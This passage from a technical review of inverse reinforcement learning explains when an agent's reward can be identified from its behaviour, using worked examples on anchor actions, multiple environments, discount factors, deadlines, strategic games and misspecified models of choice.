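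Step 3 is slow because each new guess requires solving another decision problem. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids this loop and trains two to three times faster than the fastest rival methods in most of its tests. The method first learns from the demonstrations how $Q$ changes as an action varies slightly, then infers a separate offset for each state. That offset is the part of the value function that behaviour does not reveal, so the method still needs another source for it.

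### Rewards that depend only on the state

Justin Fu and colleagues published a method in 2018 called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It trains two systems against each other. A classifier tries to tell the demonstrator's transitions from a learner's, and the learner tries to fool it. The classifier gives each transition a score of the form

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

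where $g$ is meant to be the reward and $h$ is a potential, as in potential shaping. It then estimates the probability that the transition came from the demonstrator as $\exp(f)/(\exp(f) + \pi(a \mid s))$, where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy.

If training succeeds completely, the learner behaves like the demonstrator and the classifier does no better than chance, so the probability is one half. Then $\exp(f) = \pi(a \mid s)$, so the score is the logarithm of the policy. Kang points out that economists can get the same quantity directly from the choice probabilities. Any further information has to come from splitting the score into $g$ and $h$.

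Kang proves that the split is unique, up to a constant added to the reward, under four conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does $g$.
- Each action has a single, certain result.
- Every state can follow some other state or itself, and the possible next states overlap enough to connect all the states with one another.
- Training reaches its exact end point.

The two-state example meets the first three if the agent's reward depends only on where it is. The method would then find that B is worth 2.77 more per step than A.

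Behaviour can contradict the assumption that reward depends only on the state. If the agent stayed in B only 60% of the time, no state-only reward would fit exactly. But behaviour can't confirm the assumption, because rewards that depend on the action fit just as well.

The assumption can be useful when it is roughly right. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. According to Rawat and Rust, a robot trained by an earlier adversarial method failed completely, while the reward from Fu and colleagues' method let the robot learn to crawl.

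### Anchor actions

Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state in advance. For Harold Zurcher's buses, this anchor action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. Kang sets out how the other rewards follow:

1. The ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference between the two actions' long-run values.
2. The softmax formula for the anchor action $a_s$ gives one equation for each state, in which only the values are unknown:
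$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_s)\,V(s') - \lambda \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$$
3. With the values known, subtracting the discounted future from each $Q(s,a)$ leaves the immediate reward.

If staying earns 0 in both states of the example, the equation for A is $V(A) = 0.5\,V(A) + 1.61$, so $V(A)$ is 3.22. The corresponding equation for B gives $V(B) = 0.45$. Moving must then earn 2.77 in A and −2.77 in B. If moving earns 0 in both states instead, staying must earn −0.92 in A and 0.92 in B.

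Kang says the anchor is a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". Kang is right about behaviour in the original environment. Any anchor can fit any softmax policy, so no amount of data from that environment could reveal a wrong one. But a wrong anchor can make predictions about a changed environment wrong.

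Suppose a wall now blocks the way from A to B, and the agent knows it. Both actions leave it in A, so its future is the same whichever it takes, and only the immediate rewards matter. Here are four rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly, and what each predicts:

| Assumption | A, move | A, stay | B, stay | B, move | Predicted attempts to move out of A after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
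| Reward is the log of the policy | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |
| Staying earns 0 | 2.77 | 0 | 0 | −2.77 | 94% |
| Moving earns 0 | 0 | −0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 72% |
| Reward depends only on the state, and A earns 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 50% |

If staying really earns nothing, the agent will keep trying to move 94% of the time. An economist who wrongly anchored the reward for moving would predict 72%, and one who assumed a state-only reward would predict 50%.

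Some predictions don't depend on the anchor. If someone subtracts a known amount from the agent's reward each time it moves, without changing the transition law, all four rewards predict the same response. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues that identifies important classes of such predictions.

An anchor can also have a real justification. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Peter Lee and colleagues of serialised fiction, in which the anchor is giving up on the story, with the reward set to 0 from then on. That seems reasonable, though a reader who quits at a cliffhanger may not feel the same as one who quits after a dull chapter.

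### Reporting every reward that fits

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can report the whole feasible reward set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data this takes for an optimal demonstrator. They let the observer query both the demonstrator and the environment in any state, and they count an estimated set as accurate if every reward in it is close to some reward in the true set, and vice versa. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, tasks of $H$ steps, a permitted error of $\epsilon$ and a permitted chance of failure of $\delta$, the number of samples needed is of the order of

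$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(S + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Halving the error takes about four times as many samples, and doubling the task length takes about eight times as many. No method can do better in the worst case. Metelli and colleagues show that sampling every state and action equally often matches this limit up to logarithmic factors.

They also found that narrowing the set has a drawback. If the only restriction is a limit on the size of the rewards, a small error in the transition law causes only a small error in the set. If the reward can also depend only on the state, a small error can change the set a lot. Suppose the demonstrator always picks an action that leads to one place very slightly more often than the alternative does. An equally slight error in the estimated probabilities can reverse this, so that the demonstrator seems to prefer the other place. In their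 example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the sets inferred from the true and estimated probabilities are at least 1 apart however small the error is.

The rewards that fit the observed behaviour, called the feasible set, may lead to different policies in a new environment, so the set alone does not determine what to do there. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing approaches into three kinds. Best-case methods pick any reward that fits, which may not be the right one. Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest, which can be too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss over a bounded part of the feasible set.

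To find the policy with the smallest average loss across the rewards that fit, an analyst needs only the average of those rewards, or centroid, which Lazzati and Metelli give in closed form. A policy's loss under a given reward is the best achievable value minus the policy's own value. The best achievable value doesn't depend on which policy the analyst picks, and a policy's average value under many rewards equals its value under the average reward. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the one that is best for the centroid.

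The average depends on how the analyst weights the rewards. Analysts commonly give equal weight to every reward function whose entries all lie between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies over others. In the two-state environment, rewards drawn this way make staying put in both states optimal about 14% of the time, and each of the other three fixed policies about 29%. Staying put in both states is optimal only if neither state is much better to stay in than the other. Lazzati and Metelli therefore propose weights that make every policy equally likely in advance.

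Treating policies equally removes one arbitrary preference, but it does not determine how the weight is spread among the rewards that fit each policy. That spread is what matters once the observer knows the policy.

Belomestny and colleagues choose one reward from the compatible set for softmax policies instead. They apply a least-squares criterion to the soft Bellman equation, which links reward, value and policy for these agents, and give more weight to the states and actions that occur more often in the demonstrator's behaviour. This yields exactly one reward, though they note that choosing it does not remove the ambiguity.

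### Fast convergence to what?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories. The excess error in reproducing the demonstrator's behaviour shrinks at the same rate. Earlier bounds on how well the reward fits shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 times as many trajectories would reduce the old bound by a factor of 10 and the new one by a factor of 100.

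The weights converge to the best fit within the chosen class of rewards, even if no reward in that class fits well. This best fit is unique only if different weights always produce different behaviour, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume. Even a unique and perfect fit may be wrong. For example, if an agent is rewarded for the journey from A to B, an analyst whose only feature is "being in B" will become increasingly certain that being in B is worth 2.77.

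Other guarantees apply to different target rewards. Belomestny and colleagues bound the distance from the estimated reward to their least-squares representative. Rawat and Rust describe GLADIUS, a method by Enoch Kang and colleagues whose error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of observations plus one over the number of training steps. GLADIUS uses an anchor action, so it converges on a wrong reward if the anchor is wrong.

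### Better routes without the true reward

A false reward sometimes does no harm. The Google Maps study mentioned earlier, which Matt Barnes and colleagues published in 2024, is the largest real-world application Rawat and Rust know of. Its reward function is meant to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It led to better routes, but it could have done so without capturing those trade-offs correctly.

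The engineers wanted to recommend routes on the same road network that the trips came from, where every reward that fits a softmax traveller ranks the routes in the same order. Rawat and Rust similarly argue that a study of Shanghai taxis succeeded because each turn on a road network has a predictable result and the researchers only wanted to match the drivers' routes.

They are more worried about self-driving cars. If engineers learn a reward from city driving and fail to separate what drivers want from how city traffic moves, the car may drive well in the city but badly in the countryside.

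## Which observations would pin the reward down?

An observer who watches a softmax agent in only one environment cannot determine one number per state in its reward function, no matter how long they watch. Watching the same agent in a second environment can determine all but one of these numbers.

### The two-state example, finished

In the two-state example, three rewards explained equally well why the agent leaves A 80% of the time and stays in B 80% of the time. Being in A is worth the same as being in B under the first reward, 2 less under the second, and 2 more under the third.

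If the agent knows it is in an environment where no action changes the state, only the immediate rewards affect its choice, as with the wall between A and B. Under the first reward, moving has an immediate advantage of 1.39 over staying, so the agent should still choose "move" with probability 0.80. Under the second, only 0.39 of the advantage was immediate, so the probability falls to about 0.60. Under the third, it rises to 0.92.

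Suppose the observer sees about 0.60. The immediate advantage of moving in A is $1.39 - 0.5\,(v(B) - v(A))$, by the formula for the reward. The new choices imply that this advantage is 0.39, so $v(B) - v(A) = 2$, and the second reward is the right one. One constant remains unknown, because adding the same number to all four rewards would not change what the agent does in these two environments or in any third one.

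The observer can check this against the agent's choices in B. If the second reward is right, the agent should choose "stay" in B about 60% of the time in the new environment. If it chose "stay" 90% of the time, no single reward would fit both environments, and the observer would have to give up one of the assumptions.

### How different the environments must be

The same reasoning works with any number of states. Each environment gives its own formula for the reward, with its own unknown value function. If the reward is the same in both, the two formulas must agree, and so for every state and action

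$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_2(a \mid s)} = \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s') - v_1(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s') + v_2(s)$$

The observer knows everything here except $v_1$ and $v_2$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if the equations determine at least one of the value functions up to a constant. They prove that observing two softmax agents with the same reward in such a pair determines that reward up to a constant, provided that some reward fits both agents.

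Their definition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Write $T^i_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1$$

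The rank, which is the number of independent equations, can never reach $2n$ because of the constant. In the two-state example, the matrix is $4 \times 4$ and has the required rank of 3. The test uses only the transition laws and the discount factors, so a researcher can run it before observing any demonstrators. It extends to three or more demonstrators by adding rows and columns for each additional one.

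The condition isn't very demanding when actions have varied effects. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the necessary rank of 35. They also tried a grid of 100 cells in which a move sometimes goes to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. Observing one agent where this happens 20% of the time and another where it happens 40% was enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

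But the reward can be hard to estimate even when the test is passed. Suppose "move" fails 1% of the time in a second version of the two-state environment. The rank is still 3, so unlimited data would identify the reward. But the agent would move out of A 80% of the time under the first reward and 79.9% under the second. Telling these apart would take roughly a million visits to A, whereas a few dozen would distinguish 80% from 60%. Cao and colleagues point out that, in general, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward when the equations are nearly redundant.

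Estimated transition laws cause a similar problem, since a tiny error can raise the rank of a matrix whose true rank is too low. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for estimated laws, requiring the matrix to pass by a margin that grows with the estimation error.

### Different discount factors

The second demonstrator can also act in the same environment as the first but care more, or less, about the future. Here is how often each of the three rewards predicts that the agent will choose "move" in A:

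| Situation | First reward | Second reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| No action changes the state, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 80% | 60% | 92% |
| Original environment, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 80% | 90% | 64% |

A more patient agent is keener to get to B if B is the better place to be, and more reluctant to leave A if A is better. If the two are equally good, patience makes no difference.

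The rank condition is simpler for two discount factors in one environment. It fails if the states can be given scores, not all equal, so that every action available in a state leads to the same average score at the next step. Differences in value that match such scores would never affect a choice, however patient the agent. Rolland and colleagues note that the same condition determines whether a reward that depends only on the state can be recovered from a single demonstrator. Cao and colleagues find that two discount factors are always enough in the linear-quadratic problems that Kalman asked about in 1964, at least for agents that value the entropy of their choices.

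All this assumes that the observer knows both discount factors. Suppose the second reward is the true one, and the observer thinks the patient agent has a discount factor of 0.7 when it is really 0.9. A reward still fits both agents perfectly and is still unique up to a constant, but it makes being in B worth 4 more than being in A, instead of 2.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a systematic test of this problem. In a toy environment with two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors tested gave a unique reward that fitted both policies, but about 40% of those rewards did badly on new tasks. With the full set of demonstrators in each test environment, a reward fitted only when the discount factors were the true ones. Adding demonstrators can therefore reveal how patient they are as well as what they want.

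### Deadlines

Observing one agent in one environment is sometimes enough to pin the reward down. In the original two-state environment, suppose the agent knows that the task will end after its next choice and that nothing depends on where it finishes. It then has no future to consider, so it behaves as it would if no action changed the state. Under the first reward, it moves out of A 80% of the time whether it has two choices left or one. Under the second, it moves out 80% of the time with two choices left and 60% with one.

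A deadline works like a series of experiments with different planning horizons. In 2021 Kim and colleagues used this to show when a single environment is enough to identify the reward, assuming each action has only one possible outcome and the final state is worth nothing. Cao and colleagues extended the result to uncertain outcomes and to any final reward that the observer knows. Both results require the reward function to stay the same at every step.

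If actions have deterministic results, it is enough that the agent can reach every state and the environment has loops of suitable lengths. The simplest suitable loop is an action that leaves the agent in its starting state. With such an action, if every state is at most $d$ steps away, a deadline of $d + 1$ steps is enough, which is two steps in the two-state example. Two loops from the starting state also work if their lengths have no common factor. For example, suppose there are three states, where A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The loops A–B–A and A–C–B–A have lengths 2 and 3, and Cao and colleagues show that a deadline of seven steps is enough.

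The loop lengths matter because of cases like a knight on a chessboard. Each move changes the colour of the knight's square, so every loop has an even length. The starting square determines the colour at every later step, so a player's preference for white squares never affects a move, and an observer can't detect it whatever the deadline. The observer also needs many separate runs up to the deadline, because the agent makes its last choice only once per run.

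### An experimenter who chooses the environments

All the results so far depend on the softmax policy. Amin and Singh instead ask what an experimenter could learn about a perfectly optimal agent by designing its environments. They assume the reward depends only on the state and want to find it up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

If the experimenter can choose any transition law at all, the procedure has two stages:

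1. Pair up the states, and let the agent choose in each pair between staying where it is and switching to the other state. Its choices show which state in each pair is better. A single environment can test every pair at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst.
2. In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1 - \alpha$. If it gambles, the state is worth no more than the gamble. Adjusting $\alpha$ halves the range of possible values each time, for all the states at once.

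The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of $d/\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. With 100 states and an error of 1% of the gap between best and worst, about 21 experiments are enough. The gambles serve the same purpose as the softmax agent's mistakes, because they turn a series of yes-or-no choices into a measurement of size.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that it is unrealistic for an experimenter to have this much control. Nobody can build a maze in which one step takes a mouse from one corner to the opposite one. They therefore also consider an experimenter who can only add or remove walls. Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest path to a spot x, and some of those paths pass through another spot, y. The mouse may care only about x, or it may also like y a little. A maze that makes x hard to reach can show which is true. In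 their example, the mouse goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which also indicates how much more the mouse likes x.

A greedy rule for choosing among the possible mazes is to pick the one that is sure to rule out the largest share of the remaining candidate reward functions, whatever the agent does. This rule provably needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. In simulations on grids of 100 cells, one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With only one maze, even the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and inference settings got at least one cell's reward wrong by more than 5.

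### A liking for sunshine

Some rewards can't be identified from behaviour in any set of environments. Suppose someone decides each day whether to go for a walk or read at home, and also likes sunshine for its own sake. Because nothing they do affects the weather, their liking for sunshine adds the same expected amount to every plan and never changes which one they choose.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the environment contains a variable whose next value depends only on its present value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state, then no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. This holds even if the variable, such as the weather, affects everything else, and even if some demonstrators live in rainy places and others in sunny ones. The colour of the knight's square is another such variable.

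An observer can still learn much about the person's tastes. If the person walks on sunny days and reads on rainy ones, the observer can infer that sunshine makes walking more attractive to them relative to reading. But the observer cannot tell whether the person prefers sunny days to rainy ones overall. With $m$ kinds of weather, at least $m - 1$ numbers stay unknown in addition to the usual constant.

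If the person can buy a train ticket to a sunnier town, the weather around them depends on what they do, and the price they are willing to pay is evidence of how much they like sunshine. So the theorem applies only to the choices the observer has seen, and doesn't imply that the preference is undetectable in principle.

Variables like this are common in economics. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard model of a firm that decides each year how much to invest. The firm's state consists of its capital and its productivity, and productivity fluctuates randomly. With 400 states and two environments that differed in how strongly productivity fluctuates, the matrix had a rank of 552, below the 799 needed.

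They then assumed that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of three known features: its sales, its remaining capital and its investment. This left only the three weights unknown. The corresponding matrix had the full rank of 803, and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. The assumption also fixed the constant, because no combination of the three features gives the same reward in every situation.

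This is consistent with the negative result, because the list of features identifies the reward by leaving out any liking for high productivity itself, so that productivity counts only through sales. That assumption is reasonable for a firm that wants profit. For a person, a list that leaves out sunshine would assume that they are indifferent to it, and a list that includes sunshine as a separate feature would leave its weight unknown. As with anchor actions, an error in the list would not worsen the fit if it concerned only something the agent can't influence.

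### Enough to predict behaviour elsewhere

An observer may only need a reward that predicts the right behaviour in some new environment. For example, someone who wants to know whether the person will walk tomorrow doesn't need to know how much they like sunshine. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the behaviour in two environments will also give the right policy in a third if and only if watching a demonstrator in the third would rule out none of those rewards.

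Watching someone in the third environment would rule out at least one of the remaining rewards unless they all lead to the same behaviour there. Comparing the ranks of matrices built from the transition laws and discount factors also shows whether they do, so nobody has to act in the new environment first.

Rolland and colleagues tried this on a grid where a wind from one of four directions pushes the agent an extra step. Because the agent can't influence the wind, its reward is not identifiable. Once they had four demonstrators, each acting under a different mix of winds, adding more gave no further information. The inferred reward differed from the true one, but an agent trained on it under a new mix of winds behaved as it would have under the true reward. They suspect, but do not prove, that four were enough because there were four wind directions. In the investment model, two demonstrators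 were enough to predict behaviour where productivity fluctuated at least 15 times as strongly as in either observed environment.

They also ask when two discount factors in one environment are enough to predict behaviour under any other. One sufficient condition is that some action "commutes" with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action gives the same probabilities for where the agent ends up. On an open plain, going north and then east leads to the same place as going east and then north. This can fail at the edge of a grid, where the agent may bump into the boundary, but the prediction still worked in their grid.

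The discussion so far has assumed that the demonstrators' policies are known exactly. With limited data, errors in the inferred reward carry over to the new environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to limit this. They use an anchor to choose one reward, without trying to resolve the ambiguity, and then ask how best to estimate that reward and use it elsewhere.

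Hao and colleagues compute a policy for a new environment by solving its equations together with those of the demonstration environment. This cancels the main effect of any misfit in the reward estimated from the demonstrations, though errors in the estimated transition laws remain. The more obvious approach, which estimates the reward first and then treats it as correct when computing the new policy, carries that misfit into the second step.

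The comparison of the two approaches used a simulator of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 128 states and 8 possible treatments. The data included 2,500 episodes of expert treatment from the original environment and 25,000 episodes of other data from the changed one. In one setting, solving everything together cut the squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The treatment policy improved much less, with its shortfall from the best possible policy falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

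Both approaches still depend on the anchor, which here is the assumed reward for giving no treatment.

### Patrols and poachers

A second agent can take the place of a second transition law. Suppose rangers divide their patrols between a river and a forest, and poachers who know the pattern choose where to go based on how many animals each place has and how likely they are to be caught there. While the rangers patrol both places equally, the risk is the same in both. If the poachers choose the river 73% of the time and their temperature $\lambda$ is 1, the river is worth 1 more to them than the forest, but their choices don't reveal how much they fear being caught.

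The rangers need to know this before they change their patrols. If they move to a 60–40 split in favour of the river, poachers who don't care about being caught will still go there 73% of the time, while those who would give up 5 units of reward to avoid certain capture will go there only half the time. Any single pattern of patrols gives one equation with two unknowns, so the rangers have to try at least two patterns to solve for both.

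Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games of this kind, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. They judge a learned reward by how much worse the leader does with it than with the true reward. They prove that in some games, watching the follower respond to one fixed policy cannot guarantee that this loss gets close to zero, even with infinite data. The part of the reward that remains unknown can therefore matter for the leader's decision.

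Their remedy is to have the leader change its policy on purpose. After an initial phase of exploration, the leader uses its current estimate of the follower's reward to pick the policy for which it expects the follower's response to be most informative, then observes that response and updates the estimate. The loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ such rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in the worst case. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method roughly matched or beat every alternative tested, including methods that had the advantage of observing the players at equilibrium.

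Compared with the earlier results, this adds a way of choosing experiments when the data are limited and only some parts of the reward matter. It still relies on strong assumptions, namely that the follower chooses by a softmax rule, that its reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that each round is a single choice with no later consequences. Bergerault and colleagues leave games that unfold over time as an open problem. Their guarantee may also require a very long initial phase, because the phase's length grows exponentially with the possible size of the rewards and with how consistently the follower picks the better option. They point out that the method can run with a shorter phase or none.

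### Experiments with people

Rawat and Rust describe it as a luxury to have experiments that show how people's behaviour changes from one environment to another. Experimenters can give participants a game with a few states and then change its rules, but they can't do the same with careers or marriages. Researchers observing real life have to rely on whatever variation occurs, which was very little in the case of the Danish car tax.

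Comparing different people is easier, but it requires them to share a reward. A patient saver and an impatient one may also want different things, and an observer who assumes they want the same things will misread a difference in taste as information about the value of future states. Following one person through changing circumstances may be safer. Rolland and colleagues suggest this, particularly for economics and finance, where conditions change constantly. It works if the person's reward stays the same and they have adapted to each change. Someone who has just moved to a new city may still shop as they did in the old one, and their behaviour in the first few weeks will be misleading.

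Deadlines seem the most practical of these methods, because an experimenter can tell participants when a game will end. They also occur naturally, as when a lease runs out. But the observer must know what the final state is worth to the person. A tenant who cleans the flat in the last month of a lease may like clean rooms or may want the deposit back.

Even a well-designed experiment depends on the softmax model, which Rolland and colleagues acknowledge people don't follow. They extend their results to a broader family of models, in which something other than entropy makes the agent spread its choices, but leave open whether any of these describes people better.

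## What happens if the assumed model of how the agent chooses is wrong?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot infer what an agent wants from any amount of behaviour without assuming something about how the agent chooses. For example, an animal that always drinks sugar water instead of plain water may like sugar water and be good at getting what it likes. It may also prefer plain water but choose so badly that it always takes the wrong bottle. Or it may want nothing and just follow the rule "drink the sweet one".

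One way to model an agent is with a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ exactly has to find a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because the planner could return $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.

Watching the agent in a second environment doesn't show whether it maximises $R$ or minimises $-R$, because both produce the same behaviour in every environment.

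This is a problem for anyone who wants to help the animal. Suppose a drink it likes is worth 1 and a drink it dislikes is worth −1. Bringing the wrong drink loses 2 compared with bringing the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, whichever drink the animal likes, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which shows that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

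### Is the true explanation the simplest one?

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then point to three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy $\pi$:

- a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
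- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

A short program can build each of these degenerate pairs from the policy. Applying any fitting planner to its reward yields the policy, so no fitting pair can have a program much shorter than the policy's own. The degenerate pairs therefore all have programs close to the minimum length. By a similar argument, the true pair $(p, R)$ is about as complex as its opposite $(-p, -R)$, which only adds two minus signs.

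All this has been proved for programming languages in which the steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this by pointing out how much detail an account of human biases needs. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate wants from mistakes.

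These are good reasons to think that the true pair is complex, but not that anything simpler produces the same behaviour. The shortest program that predicts all of someone's choices may well store what they want and how they pursue it. In that case the true pair is the simplest, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they contain the same program and a little more. The arguments for the conjecture also seem to prove too much, since they would apply equally to physics, where "a law that lists everything that ever happens" fits the data as well as the real laws do.

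Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation only 10 bits longer than another starts out about 1,000 times less likely. But the size of the gap, and even which explanation is shorter, depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in instruction for finding the worst option but not the best, the perverse explanation might be shorter, and more data would never correct the error. Simplicity might therefore give the right answer, but the observer couldn't tell from the behaviour whether it had.

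Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

### Assuming that people are sometimes rational

People constantly work out what others want, and they often reach the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational.

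In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker and has a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and think four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. Most people would try to find out which she wants by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but that works only if they assume she then acts sensibly on what she wants.

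Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to build a method on such assumptions. They assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. This still allows the perverse explanation, so they also assume either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

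With known rewards, the method has two steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict the demonstrator's policy from the layout of a task and its reward. The network becomes a model of the planner, biases included.
2. In tasks where the reward is unknown, keep the network fixed and adjust the reward until the network's output matches the demonstrator's behaviour.

Without known rewards, they first train the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjust the network and the rewards together.

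The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14-by-14 mazes with rewards on seven squares. Some were optimal and others had one of five biases, and each type came with and without softmax noise. One bias was hyperbolic discounting, which makes nearby rewards disproportionately tempting. The table shows how much of the available reward an optimal planner collected when it planned with the inferred reward. The first three methods use the same kind of network, and the last replaces it with an exact calculation suited to an optimal demonstrator.

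| Demonstrator | Network, assuming optimality | Network, assuming softmax | Network, biases learned from known rewards | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 98% |
| Hyperbolic discounter | 86% | 74% | 91% | 96% |
| Hyperbolic discounter with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 48% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 72% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the biases helps, but that the network's imprecision outweighs the benefit. That is true only of the noise-free demonstrators, where the exact calculation beat the learned model even on hyperbolic discounters, whose behaviour it misdescribes. With noise, the learned model did far better on average. The method without known rewards averaged about 85–86%, but only if the network was first trained to imitate an optimal agent. Without that training it collected almost no reward, so its success depended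 mostly on the assumption that the demonstrator was near-optimal.

### Reading a hyperbolic discounter as an exponential one

The value functions used so far discount exponentially, by the same factor $\gamma$ at every step. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward $r$ after a delay $t$ at

$$\frac{r}{1 + kt}$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the effect. The first day of delay matters much more than the thirtieth. People who would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30 days sometimes take the \$100 when they can have it today.

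Suppose someone with $k = 1$ and a temperature of 1 values a biscuit at 2 and a slice of cake at 3. Offered a biscuit today or cake tomorrow, they compare 2 with 3/2 and choose the biscuit 62% of the time. Offered a biscuit in two days or cake in three, they compare 2/3 with 3/4 and choose the cake 52% of the time.

An observer knows that the biscuit is worth 2 but assumes exponential discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$. From the first choice, the observer infers that $2 - 0.9\,r = 0.5$, so the cake is worth 1.67, less than the biscuit. From the second choice, the observer infers that the cake is worth 2.34. This disagreement suggests that the assumed model is wrong. No other discount factor would reconcile the two values, because an exponential discounter who prefers the biscuit now must still prefer it when both options are delayed equally.

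Knowing how an agent discounts future rewards isn't always enough, either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, its behaviour generally reveals too little about its reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

### Which errors are harmless?

Suppose the observer assumes the model $f$ while the real process is $g$, and settles on a reward $\hat r$ with $f(\hat r) = g(r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. In their longer work on misspecification, Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to $g$ if every such $\hat r$ is equivalent to $r^*$. They also require that $f$ can explain any behaviour $g$ produces, that the observer would infer an equivalent reward if $f$ were correct, and that $f$ and $g$ differ. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have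 the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

By the stricter standard, both versions of the softmax model are robust only to a wrong temperature. If an animal's temperature is 0.5 and one bottle is worth 1 more than the other, the animal chooses the better bottle 88% of the time. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 infers that the difference is 2. Every other difference doubles too, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Villin and colleagues likewise treat a demonstrator who is more or less random than expected as having a rescaled reward.

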